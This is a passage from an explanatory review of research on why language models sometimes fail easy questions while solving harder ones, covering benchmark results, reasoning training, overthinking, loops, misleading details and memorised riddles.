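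The researchers also sorted the questions into groups by difficulty and looked for models that did better on a harder group. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model overall, got steadily worse as the questions got harder. Codex Mini, a small OpenAI model ranked third, solved 88.5% of the "extremely easy" questions but 98.1% of the "easy" ones. Eleven of the top 20 models did no better on the easiest group than on the next-easiest, though most of the differences were small.

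Many strong models share this oddity, so its cause may lie in the questions. The difficulty ratings come from a statistical model that gives each question its own discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When discrimination varies, strong models can do worse on questions rated easier, as Codex Mini did on the easiest group.

The test conditions could also have affected the results. Each model answered once and had to reply with a single letter. Any other reply counted as a failure to follow instructions. A model can fail an easy medical question this way without lacking medical knowledge.

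### Does a stronger model solve everything a weaker one solves?

If ability and difficulty each formed a single scale and chance played no part, a stronger model would solve every question that a weaker one solves. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) checked this with results from 112 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger model got wrong. That share was well above zero for many pairs on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

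They conclude that no single ranking of models holds across all questions. That is true of strict rankings, but their test is very hard to pass. Suppose a strong model has a 0.9 chance of solving each question and a weak one has a 0.5 chance. The strong model is better on every question, yet by chance it will miss a tenth of the questions the weak one solves. Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses by the weaker model add more exceptions.

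In more recent results, failures seem to follow difficulty far more closely. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that 20 widely used models broadly follow one shared order of difficulty on each of four benchmarks. The models differ mainly in how far up that order they get before they start to fail.

The clearest case comes from research-level mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models 341 tasks based on advanced courses and texts. Each task required a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model could search a library of existing results, test its work and revise it until it had spent $200.

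OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 211 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. In the median pair, the higher-scoring model failed only two tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. GPT-6 Astra failed only one task that any other model solved.

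GPT-6 Astra solved at least 210 of the 211 tasks that Opus 5 solved. If the two models' successes were unrelated, it would have solved about 174 of them (82%). This overlap is greater than the overlap between two runs of Opus 5 with different software. When Arnal and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, it solved 218 tasks but missed 13 (about 6%) of the 211 it had solved in the standard setup.

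Chance affected these results very little. The researchers ran two models three times on a sample of 72 tasks, and each model got the same result on all three runs for 69 of them. The ability to test and revise probably explains much of this stability, because a model that sees an error message can try again after a slip that would ruin a single answer. On the 230 tasks with a single statement to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with the tools but only six when it had to write the whole proof in one go.

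### Why this is not a test for reversals

AutoformBench compares two models on the same task, but finding reversals requires comparing one model's results on easier and harder tasks. A stronger model could solve every task that a weaker one solves and still fail some easier tasks while solving harder ones.

Reversals can occur even when the overlap is perfect, meaning that each model solves everything the weaker ones solve. In the example of John's houses, suppose a weak model gets both the bedrooms and the windows wrong, a middling model gets only the windows right, and a strong model gets both right. The overlap is perfect, but the middling model has produced a reversal because it solved the harder problem and failed the easier one.

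AutoformBench's scoring could also hide such cases. About a third of the tasks contain several statements to prove, usually a main theorem and some supporting results, and a model gets credit only if it proves them all. A model that proved the main theorem but failed an easier supporting result would get the same score as one that proved nothing. Scoring each statement separately could turn these tasks into a paired test, if the main theorem required the supporting result.

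The AutoformBench results make it less likely that strong models fail easier tasks erratically, with each model failing different ones. If GPT-6 Astra had many failures peculiar to it, at least one other model would have solved each of those tasks. Any reversals that remain in its results should mostly be on tasks that the other models also fail.

This does not contradict the *Nature* study. Zhou and colleagues tested much weaker models, which gave short answers and had no means of checking them. One would expect such models to make errors on easy problems, and a tool that reports errors would remove them.

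### The leading models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of this year's leading models on easy-hard pairs, so the evidence on them is indirect. Some of it shows that models now answer a range of easy questions reliably, whereas Zhou and colleagues could find no such range. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty. In the common languages Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80, so they had no reversals between levels.

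However, only 20 of the problems were at the easiest level, so a model with a perfect score on them could still make occasional errors on problems that easy. The models were also reliable only in a narrow range. When they solved the same problems in obscure programming languages, the best result in any of these languages was 11.2%.

Stronger models seem to fail easy questions less often, since the best models Vendrow and colleagues tested on corrected GSM8K problems made far fewer errors than the weakest.

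The errors that remain may be more likely to recur. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines how much of a model's error is random, meaning that it changes from one attempt to the next. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, larger models' errors were less random on the easy questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so. If this holds for easy-hard pairs, a larger model would have fewer reversals caused by bad luck, and a larger share of its remaining reversals would be systematic. But faulty answer keys would also make the remaining failures look systematic.

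*GENSTRAT* (2026) predicts how well a model should play each strategy game from its results on similar games, then measures how far its results differ from the prediction, after subtracting the part due to noise. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, had by far the most uneven results of the nine models tested in April. This fits the idea that newer models are more consistent, but one old model is weak evidence for a trend, and the study compares similar games rather than pairs of easy and hard tasks.

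A model can't have more reversals than failures on easy questions. If it fails 0.5% of the easy questions in a set, its reversal rate is at most 0.5%, however many hard questions it solves. The reversal share has no such limit. If the model also fails 0.5% of the hard questions, and the failures are unrelated, half of its mixed results will be reversals. At these failure rates, ConsisEval's 298 mathematics pairs would produce one or two reversals per run, too few to tell whether the next model is any better.

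## Does training models to reason reduce reversals?

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before answering. Developers train them mainly through reinforcement learning on questions with answers that a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers.

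Like other improvements in ability, training models to reason could reduce reversals by preventing failures on easy questions, or add to them by helping models solve more hard questions while still failing easier ones.

### What the training does to success probabilities

GRPO, a common form of this training, has the model attempt each question several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model has a 50% chance of solving a question, a group of eight attempts includes both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. With a 1% chance, this happens only 8% of the time, and with no chance it never happens. The training should therefore help most with questions the model already solves sometimes.

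In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on problems from MATH, the competition benchmark. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 test problems before and after training. Accuracy rose most, by about 35 percentage points, on problems the models had previously solved about 60% of the time. Problems the models already solved reliably had little room to improve. After training, the models still solved none of the test problems that had been out of their reach before, a limit the researchers call a "coverage wall".

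They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each answer included the essential steps of a correct solution and whether the model carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, usually had the right plan. GRPO mainly improved execution. It substantially reduced elementary mathematical mistakes and basic errors of logic, but not mistakes about high-school mathematics.

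The trained model was also less sensitive to sampling temperature. Before training, high temperatures made it fail problems it could solve at low ones. After training, its success probabilities were similar across the range tested.

The coverage wall may not apply to much larger models with more varied training. In the researchers' toy version of the task, the trained model solved more new problems with four times as much training data.

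### What this predicts for reversals

The probability of a reversal is *b*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the model answers the easy question correctly and *b* is the same probability for the hard one. Training makes reversals rarer only if it reduces failures on the easy question by a larger factor than it increases successes on the hard one. The invented pairs below show how much the effect of training depends on the starting values of *a* and *b*.

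| Easy question before training | Easy (*a*) | Hard (*b*) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually solved, with some slips | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 8% → 3.5% |
| Almost always solved | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.8% → 1.4% |
| Usually failed | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.95 | 42% → 47.5% |
| Never solved | 0 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.95 | 60% → 95% |

In the first pair, reversals come from chance errors in execution, and GRPO improved execution most. Such reversals should become rarer, unless the model already made almost no execution errors, as in the second pair.

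In the last two pairs, the reversals are systematic, because the model is more likely to solve the hard question than the easy one. If the model always misreads the easy question in the same way, no attempt earns a reward, so the training has nothing to reinforce. The model may also get better at the hard question, which makes the reversal more frequent. Systematic reversals may therefore survive the training and make up a larger share of the reversals that remain.

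### The Alice in Wonderland problems

One way to look for recurring failures is to pose the same simple question with different numbers. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a problem about how many sisters Alice's brother has, given the number of brothers and sisters Alice has. If Alice has three sisters, the answer is four, because Alice is also his sister.

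The researchers wrote four variations of the problem that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and collected at least 30 answers for each combination of variation and prompt style. The best standard models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, which averaged 59%, 51% and 48% correct. Most others were below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

Results varied widely between the variations, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 solved one variation nearly every time and another almost never. Each had at least 30 answers, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

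The models could do the arithmetic and understood the family relations. Models that had almost always failed the original question did well when given the same description of the family and asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. They did better on these simpler questions, so this comparison gives no sign of reversals.

GPT-4 nearly always solves the Alice problem with some numbers and nearly always fails it with others, which could produce systematic reversals. Suppose a harder question includes the Alice problem, and GPT-4 solves the harder question 40% of the time. The pair looks normal if the easy question uses numbers that GPT-4 nearly always handles, but it shows a systematic reversal if the easy question uses numbers that GPT-4 nearly always gets wrong, even though both versions are equally difficult for a person.

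Nezhurina and colleagues switched to less widely published versions of the problem for the reasoning models, because the original might have been in newer models' training data. One version replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares results on this version with those on MATH-500, the test set Qin and colleagues used, and on AIME, a much harder American mathematics competition for high-school students.

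| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning training helped on average. Across the friends problem and two harder versions, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, while even the largest standard models stayed well below 20%. But most reasoning models still did much better on some variations of the friends problem than on others. This was true both of models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, and of models trained only to imitate worked solutions, such as s1.1.

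These results fit the prediction that average success rises while some recurring failures remain. But they don't show that such failures are unavoidable, since OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with only weak fluctuations. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training. To show the effect of such exposure, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. On most variations, the model went from almost no correct answers to almost all, but it still did poorly on a slightly different version with both Alice and a brother called Bob.

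The striking contrast with AIME is not a strict reversal, because AIME problems don't contain questions about Alice's friends. The study also tested only a few variations, on models from 2025 or earlier.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Puzzles that come in different sizes provide much better easy-hard pairs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-criticized Apple study, used four of them. In the best known, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the solver must first move the top seven out of the way, so the larger puzzle contains the smaller one.

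The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model from which DeepSeek developed it. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. The standard versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the largest ones.

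The paper's summary goes further and reports that standard models "surprisingly outperform" reasoning models on simple tasks. Part of the evidence comes from giving both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, which favours standard models on easy puzzles because their shorter answers leave room for more attempts. The paper also compares ordinary accuracy, but with 25 attempts each, two models that each succeed about 90% of the time could differ by 15 points by chance.

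Even if the small loss on easy puzzles is real, the reasoning models' accuracy within each puzzle still fell as the number of required moves rose. There could still have been chance reversals between neighbouring sizes, but the averages show no sign of systematic ones.

With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. This is strange because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for ten, so the first 1,023 moves can be identical.

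The model failed both puzzles, so this is not a reversal. As with the Alice problems, it carried out a procedure in one setting but not in another. Chance may partly explain this. If every move had a 1% risk of error, the first error would come around move 100 on average, but about 40% of the time it would come within the first 50 moves.

### The replies to Apple

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing as the most discussed of the four puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Apple's revised paper leaves these out and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved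 in only 11 moves.

Critics also objected that a long list of moves might exceed a model's output limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but replied that the models' mistakes came much too early for the limit to be the main cause. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that, in a preliminary test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on a 15-disk puzzle when asked for a short program that prints the solution. This tests a different ability, because a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks also works for five. Writing it requires knowing the method but not applying it thousands of times without a mistake.

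The two results are compatible if the models had the right plan but executed it unreliably, as Qin and colleagues found with mathematics problems. Apple's finding that giving the models the algorithm did not help is consistent with this. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 77% and the ten-disk puzzle 36%. However, random sampling was not the main source of the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at about the same puzzle sizes at a temperature of zero.

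The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in Tower of Hanoi is trivial to work out. This argument applies to another of Apple's contrasts, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Neither puzzle contains the other, so the contrast shows uneven skills. Apple's researchers suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

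None of these objections affects the results on the smallest puzzles, where the standard models did at least as well.

### Does long reasoning cause errors on easy questions?

Reasoning models often write far more than an easy question needs. If the extra text introduces mistakes, reasoning could cause reversals. The best evidence comes from models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off, because the same model can answer the same questions with and without it.

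In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) built S1-Bench, a set of 422 very easy questions. They kept a question only if each of four small standard models answered it correctly on all 30 attempts. Qwen3-32B got every question right on every attempt with thinking off. With thinking on, it scored 99.9% and wrote more than six times as much. Other large reasoning models mostly scored above 99% too.

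The serious failures came from small reasoning models, such as Nemotron-8B (80%), R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (81%) and s1.1-7B (89%). S1-Bench counts a response as a failure if the answer is wrong or if the model does not properly end its reasoning and give a separate final answer. The second problem accounts for about three-quarters of Nemotron-8B's failures and nearly all of s1.1-7B's, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B mostly gave wrong answers.

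S1-Bench can show harm from reasoning but hardly any benefit, since standard models already score close to 100%. The 1,460 simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) left slightly more room for improvement. One is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Thinking tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
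| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

In these four comparisons, thinking removed between 44% and 73% of the errors, although the paper's summary suggests that thinking models often use hundreds of tokens on simple questions "without improving performance". The gain is only a few percentage points for a lot of text, but it also lowers the highest possible reversal rate. For Claude Sonnet 4, that limit fell from 2.6% to 0.7% on questions like these.

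Long reasoning can clearly reduce accuracy when an easy question contains irrelevant material. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added unrelated mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer.

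On problems with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only when Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason and ranked its answers by length. The long reasoning may therefore have been a symptom of confusion instead of its cause. When they controlled the length through the instructions, R1 showed no such drop, but Claude Opus 4 still got worse. They found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K.

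More recent studies suggest that extra reasoning causes most of its harm on harder questions. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took models that reason about pictures, interrupted them after each reasoning step, and made them answer immediately. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended ones, the model gave the right answer at some step but ended with a wrong one. These figures probably include some lucky guesses, because each interruption gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

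The losses were largest on the harder benchmarks. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams and the easiest benchmark for most of the models, full reasoning beat an immediate answer for all five models, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points. If reasoning changes a model's correct answers to wrong ones mainly on hard questions, the model will have fewer reversals, because a reversal requires a correct answer to the harder question.

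*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) found a similar pattern on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. More reasoning made no significant difference on the two simpler benchmarks and was harmful only on highly complex tasks. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six open models produced an average of 64% of their thinking tokens after their accuracy had peaked, but generating more tokens after the peak did not mean a larger loss of accuracy.

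### Models that get stuck in loops

Sometimes a reasoning model repeats the same text until it reaches its output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. For each model, they compared the 20 problems that were easiest for it with the 20 that were hardest.

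Most models looped more on the hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of those at easy ones. The exceptions were Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then kept repeating sentences about how they were going to present it. They got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems because they solved more of them.

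The marking method determines whether such a response counts as a failure. A program that accepts the first stated answer would mark it correct, but S1-Bench would mark it wrong if the loop kept the model from finishing its reasoning. Under S1-Bench's marking, a model could therefore show a systematic reversal on a pair even though it had solved the easy question.

The comparison used a temperature of zero, where loops are most common. They mostly disappear at higher temperatures, so ordinary users may rarely see them. Some additional reinforcement learning did not remove the loops at a temperature of zero. Phi-4-reasoning looped on 43% of all its attempts, and the version with the extra training looped on 45%.

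### What can be inferred without a direct test

None of these studies counted reversals on the same easy-hard pairs before and after reasoning training. Qin and colleagues followed individual problems through the training but did not pair easy problems with hard ones. Comparing a model with thinking on and off is an imperfect substitute, because the model has had the reasoning training in both modes. The comparison shows the effect of writing out the work, which is only part of what the training changes.

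They can still give a rough idea of the balance between fewer easy failures and more hard successes. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the four models on hard reasoning problems. The last two columns below are new calculations of how often a model would solve a hard question but fail a simple one if the questions were paired at random and the results were unrelated.

| Model | Hard solved, thinking off | Hard solved, thinking on | Calculated rate, off | Calculated rate, on |
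|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 29.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 47.7% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.9% | 55.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1% | 58.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Thinking makes all three Qwen models better at simple questions, but the rate still rises because their successes on hard questions grow by a larger factor than their failures on simple ones shrink. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improves enough on the simple questions for the rate to fall. The consistency score, which under these assumptions equals accuracy on the simple questions, improves for all four models.

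The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of thinking on hard questions, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose most of the hard tasks on the basis that a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it. It also pairs questions at random, whereas the two results in a true easy-hard pair tend to be related. The calculation shows only that reasoning can make a model better at easy questions and still increase its reversal rate.

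Apple's experiment comes closest to a direct test. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same model before and after reasoning training, and each Tower of Hanoi puzzle contains the smaller ones. The number of successes at each size would be enough to calculate how often each model solves a larger puzzle and fails a smaller one. With 25 attempts per size, the estimates would be rough, but the models could be run thousands more times on the same puzzles.

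## Why does a model fail the easier problem?

Bad luck, faulty answer keys and overlong reasoning account for some reversals. The others must come from something that lowers the model's accuracy more on the easy question than on the hard one. Poor arithmetic is not enough, because it would cause errors on both questions, and probably more on the hard one, which usually requires more arithmetic.

Researchers have suggested several reasons a model might fail the easier problem. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change only one thing about a question. Much of the other evidence comes from comparing questions that differ in several ways.

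### Questions that are easy only for people

A question that people find easy may be hard for the model. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 8,640 French quiz questions. The questions cover 288 topics, each with beginner, confirmed and expert levels. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses will be right about 25% of the time.

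Across all topics, the models correctly answered 60% of the beginner questions, 52% of the confirmed ones and 48% of the expert ones, so the human labels were a reasonable guide overall. Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the same questions from the six topics on which the models did worst. The speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner to expert level, while the models stayed close to 25% at every level.

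The choice of topics makes this flat result almost inevitable. If the models' average score on a topic is close to the guessing rate, they can't do much better than guessing at one level unless they do worse than guessing at another. Five people are also too few for a precise comparison. Still, on some topics the label "beginner" evidently does not help predict whether a model will know the answer. If a model guesses at every question in a topic, half of its mixed results will be reversals.

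Some gaps look odd to a person. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a market trader. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and similar sources cover popular culture less systematically.

Human difficulty ratings also only partly match which mathematics problems models fail. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave problems to eight models and counted how many failed each one. The rank correlation between this count and human difficulty ratings was 0.54 for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 0.35 for HARP, another set of mathematics problems. With eight models, the count can take only nine values, which lowers the correlations somewhat, but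 probably not enough to explain why they are this far below 1.

A model may still contain information about how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell, in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes, which predict a difficulty rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. For AMC problems, whose ratings are based on human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. For problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, the correlation was 0.81. For GSM8K, whose ratings are based on other language models' results, it was only 0.58.

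They conclude that models represent human difficulty better than they represent difficulty for other models. But the two kinds of rating came from different sets of problems. GSM8K contains only school arithmetic, and fairly similar problems are harder to rank. Bao and colleagues' data would allow a fairer test that uses both kinds of rating for the same problems.

Lugoloobi and Russell also pushed a small Qwen model's internal activity, while it worked, in the direction that the probe associated with easy problems. The model wrote shorter answers and solved more problems at every level of difficulty, which shows that the direction affects its behaviour. However, part of the benefit came from preventing the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space, so the experiment does not show that misjudging difficulty makes models fail easy questions.

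Questions that people find easy can be hard for models. This can explain failures on quiz questions, and Huang and colleagues used it to explain their results on MATH-Perturb. It explains much less about true easy-hard pairs, where saying that the easy question is harder for the model only restates that the model consistently does worse on it. We would still need to know what makes that question harder.

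### Details that mislead

A model may fail the easier problem because the question contains a detail it should ignore. Yang and colleagues give a ConsisEval example in which a team of four painters works three-eighths of a day, every day, for three weeks. The easy question asks how many hours each painter worked. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 9 hours by 21 days to get 189, but then divided by four, the number of painters, and answered 47.25.

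In the hard version, each painter earns 80 yuan an hour, and the question is how much remains of 70,000 yuan after paying all four. GPT-4 again found 189 hours per painter. It multiplied by four to get 756 hours, calculated wages of 60,480 yuan and correctly answered 9,520. A tendency to use every number in a problem would produce this reversal, because the number of painters is needed only for the hard question.

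The painters illustrate one of five types of error that the researchers found in GPT-4's mathematics reversals.

| Error | What the easy question asks for | Correct answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an irrelevant detail | Hours worked by each painter | 189 | 47.25 |
| Using the wrong figure | Weekly hours of dance practice | 5 | 7 |
| Misreading the question | Cost of travel | $1,000 | $600 |
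| Counting from the wrong day | Days until a beanstalk is taller than a window | 3 | 4 |
| Miscalculating | Number of cards someone had at first | 150 | 100 |

The hard wording also seems to help in the travel and beanstalk cases. The easy travel question gives the cost of supplies and of "tickets for travel", then asks how much travel costs. GPT-4 gave only the cost of the tickets, which is a defensible reading. The hard version refers to "total travel expenses", which makes it clearer that the supplies count too.

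The beanstalk starts at 4 feet and doubles every day, and the window is 20 feet up. GPT-4 counted the starting height as day 1, so its answer was one day too late. In the hard version, someone cuts the plant "on the third day after planting it", so the model no longer has to work out the number of days. This pair arguably fails the containment requirement.

In the other two cases, the hard question contains no obvious help. GPT-4 doubled Thursday's dance practice instead of Tuesday's, and it made a mistake while rearranging an equation for the cards. These mistakes could be bad luck, particularly since GPT-4 had only three attempts at most questions.

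These cases suggest that text added to make a question harder can sometimes make it clearer, by giving an irrelevant number a use or by settling what a phrase means. But there are only five cases, and the researchers do not report how common each type of error was. They write that the deeper reasons "remain unclear".

### An experiment with red herrings

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) directly tested the effect of irrelevant details. Each of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems had two versions with the same correct answer, one with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, and one without it. Thirty-eight models attempted each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, giving about 45,000 marked answers.

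With the passage, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Only the passage differed, so it must have caused the drop.

Akimitsu also had each model rate the problems' difficulty without solving them. The table divides the results into four groups by these ratings. The last column is a new calculation from the published figures.

| Model's own rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost |
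|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| Fairly easy | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| Fairly hard | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
| Hardest | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

Adding a few irrelevant sentences made the problems that the models had rated easiest harder for them than the problems they had rated fairly hard. The models solved 49.0% of the easiest problems with the added sentences and 59.4% of the fairly hard ones without them. These problems do not form easy-hard pairs, but a similar passage that appeared only in the easy question of a pair could systematically cause models to fail that question and solve the hard one.

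The evidence that red herrings do the most damage on easy problems is weaker. Even without the passage, the model never found the answer in 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest group, compared with 14% in the easiest group. The passage can't lower a success rate that is already zero. When Akimitsu left out pairs with a success rate below 20%, the link between rated difficulty and damage was no longer statistically significant.

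Reasoning models were not clearly better at ignoring the passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability "confers no protection". But the reasoning models started with higher accuracy, so they lost a smaller share of their correct answers, about 17% compared with 31% for the others. Both comparisons are rough because only five models had no reasoning mode.

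Asking for an explanation did not help the models ignore the passage either. It raised accuracy by about six points overall, but the passage still lowered accuracy by roughly as much as it did without explanations. The models usually gave complete explanations that led logically to the wrong answer.

When the passage was present, reasoning models changed their answers between attempts slightly more often. Models with no reasoning mode were slightly more likely to repeat the same answer, so their failures caused by a red herring are somewhat more likely to recur.

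### The car wash

Even a relevant detail can mislead a model. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants their car washed, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance is so short, ignoring that the car has to be there.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorted the failures on a similar question, with a distance of 100 metres. In about 70% of them, the model treated the question as only about distance. In about 10%, it wrote that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

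A model can fail an easier problem even when it has the knowledge to solve it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving on all 100 attempts when the prompt contained only the question and an instruction to reason in a structured way. With the same instruction inside two longer prompts, the model recommended driving on none of 20 attempts for the first prompt and six of 20 for the second. Seven responses to the second prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the destination, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

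These failures are not reversals, because the question was not paired with a harder one. But they show that the text around an easy question can change a model's chance of answering it correctly from near 0 to near 1. A test that adds a long standard prompt to its questions could therefore cause some of the failures it reports.

### Familiar solutions to altered questions

A model that has seen a puzzle many times may still give the usual answer when the puzzle is changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 riddles and an altered version of each that needs no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

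Nine models answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions than on the riddles. The table compares their results with those of some of the models.

| | Riddles solved | Altered versions solved | Minimum reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
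| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | none |

The last column is a new calculation that treats the riddle as the hard question. The reversal rate is at least the gap between the two accuracies. These models were among the strongest available in early 2026, though newer ones now exist.

The pairs do not meet the containment requirement, because a solver can realise that Friday is a horse without counting days. The altered versions are easier only in the sense that people solve them more often. Some are also strange questions. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone else who has keys.

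To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (43% higher odds per standard deviation increase in the memory score) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (24% lower odds).

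This fits the idea that the same memory helps a model with one question and misleads it on the other. But the researchers did not control what the models had memorised, so the link could have another cause. Remembering a riddle also doesn't always lead to the error, since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered versions.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no familiar solution to mislead them. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say that Friday is the horse.

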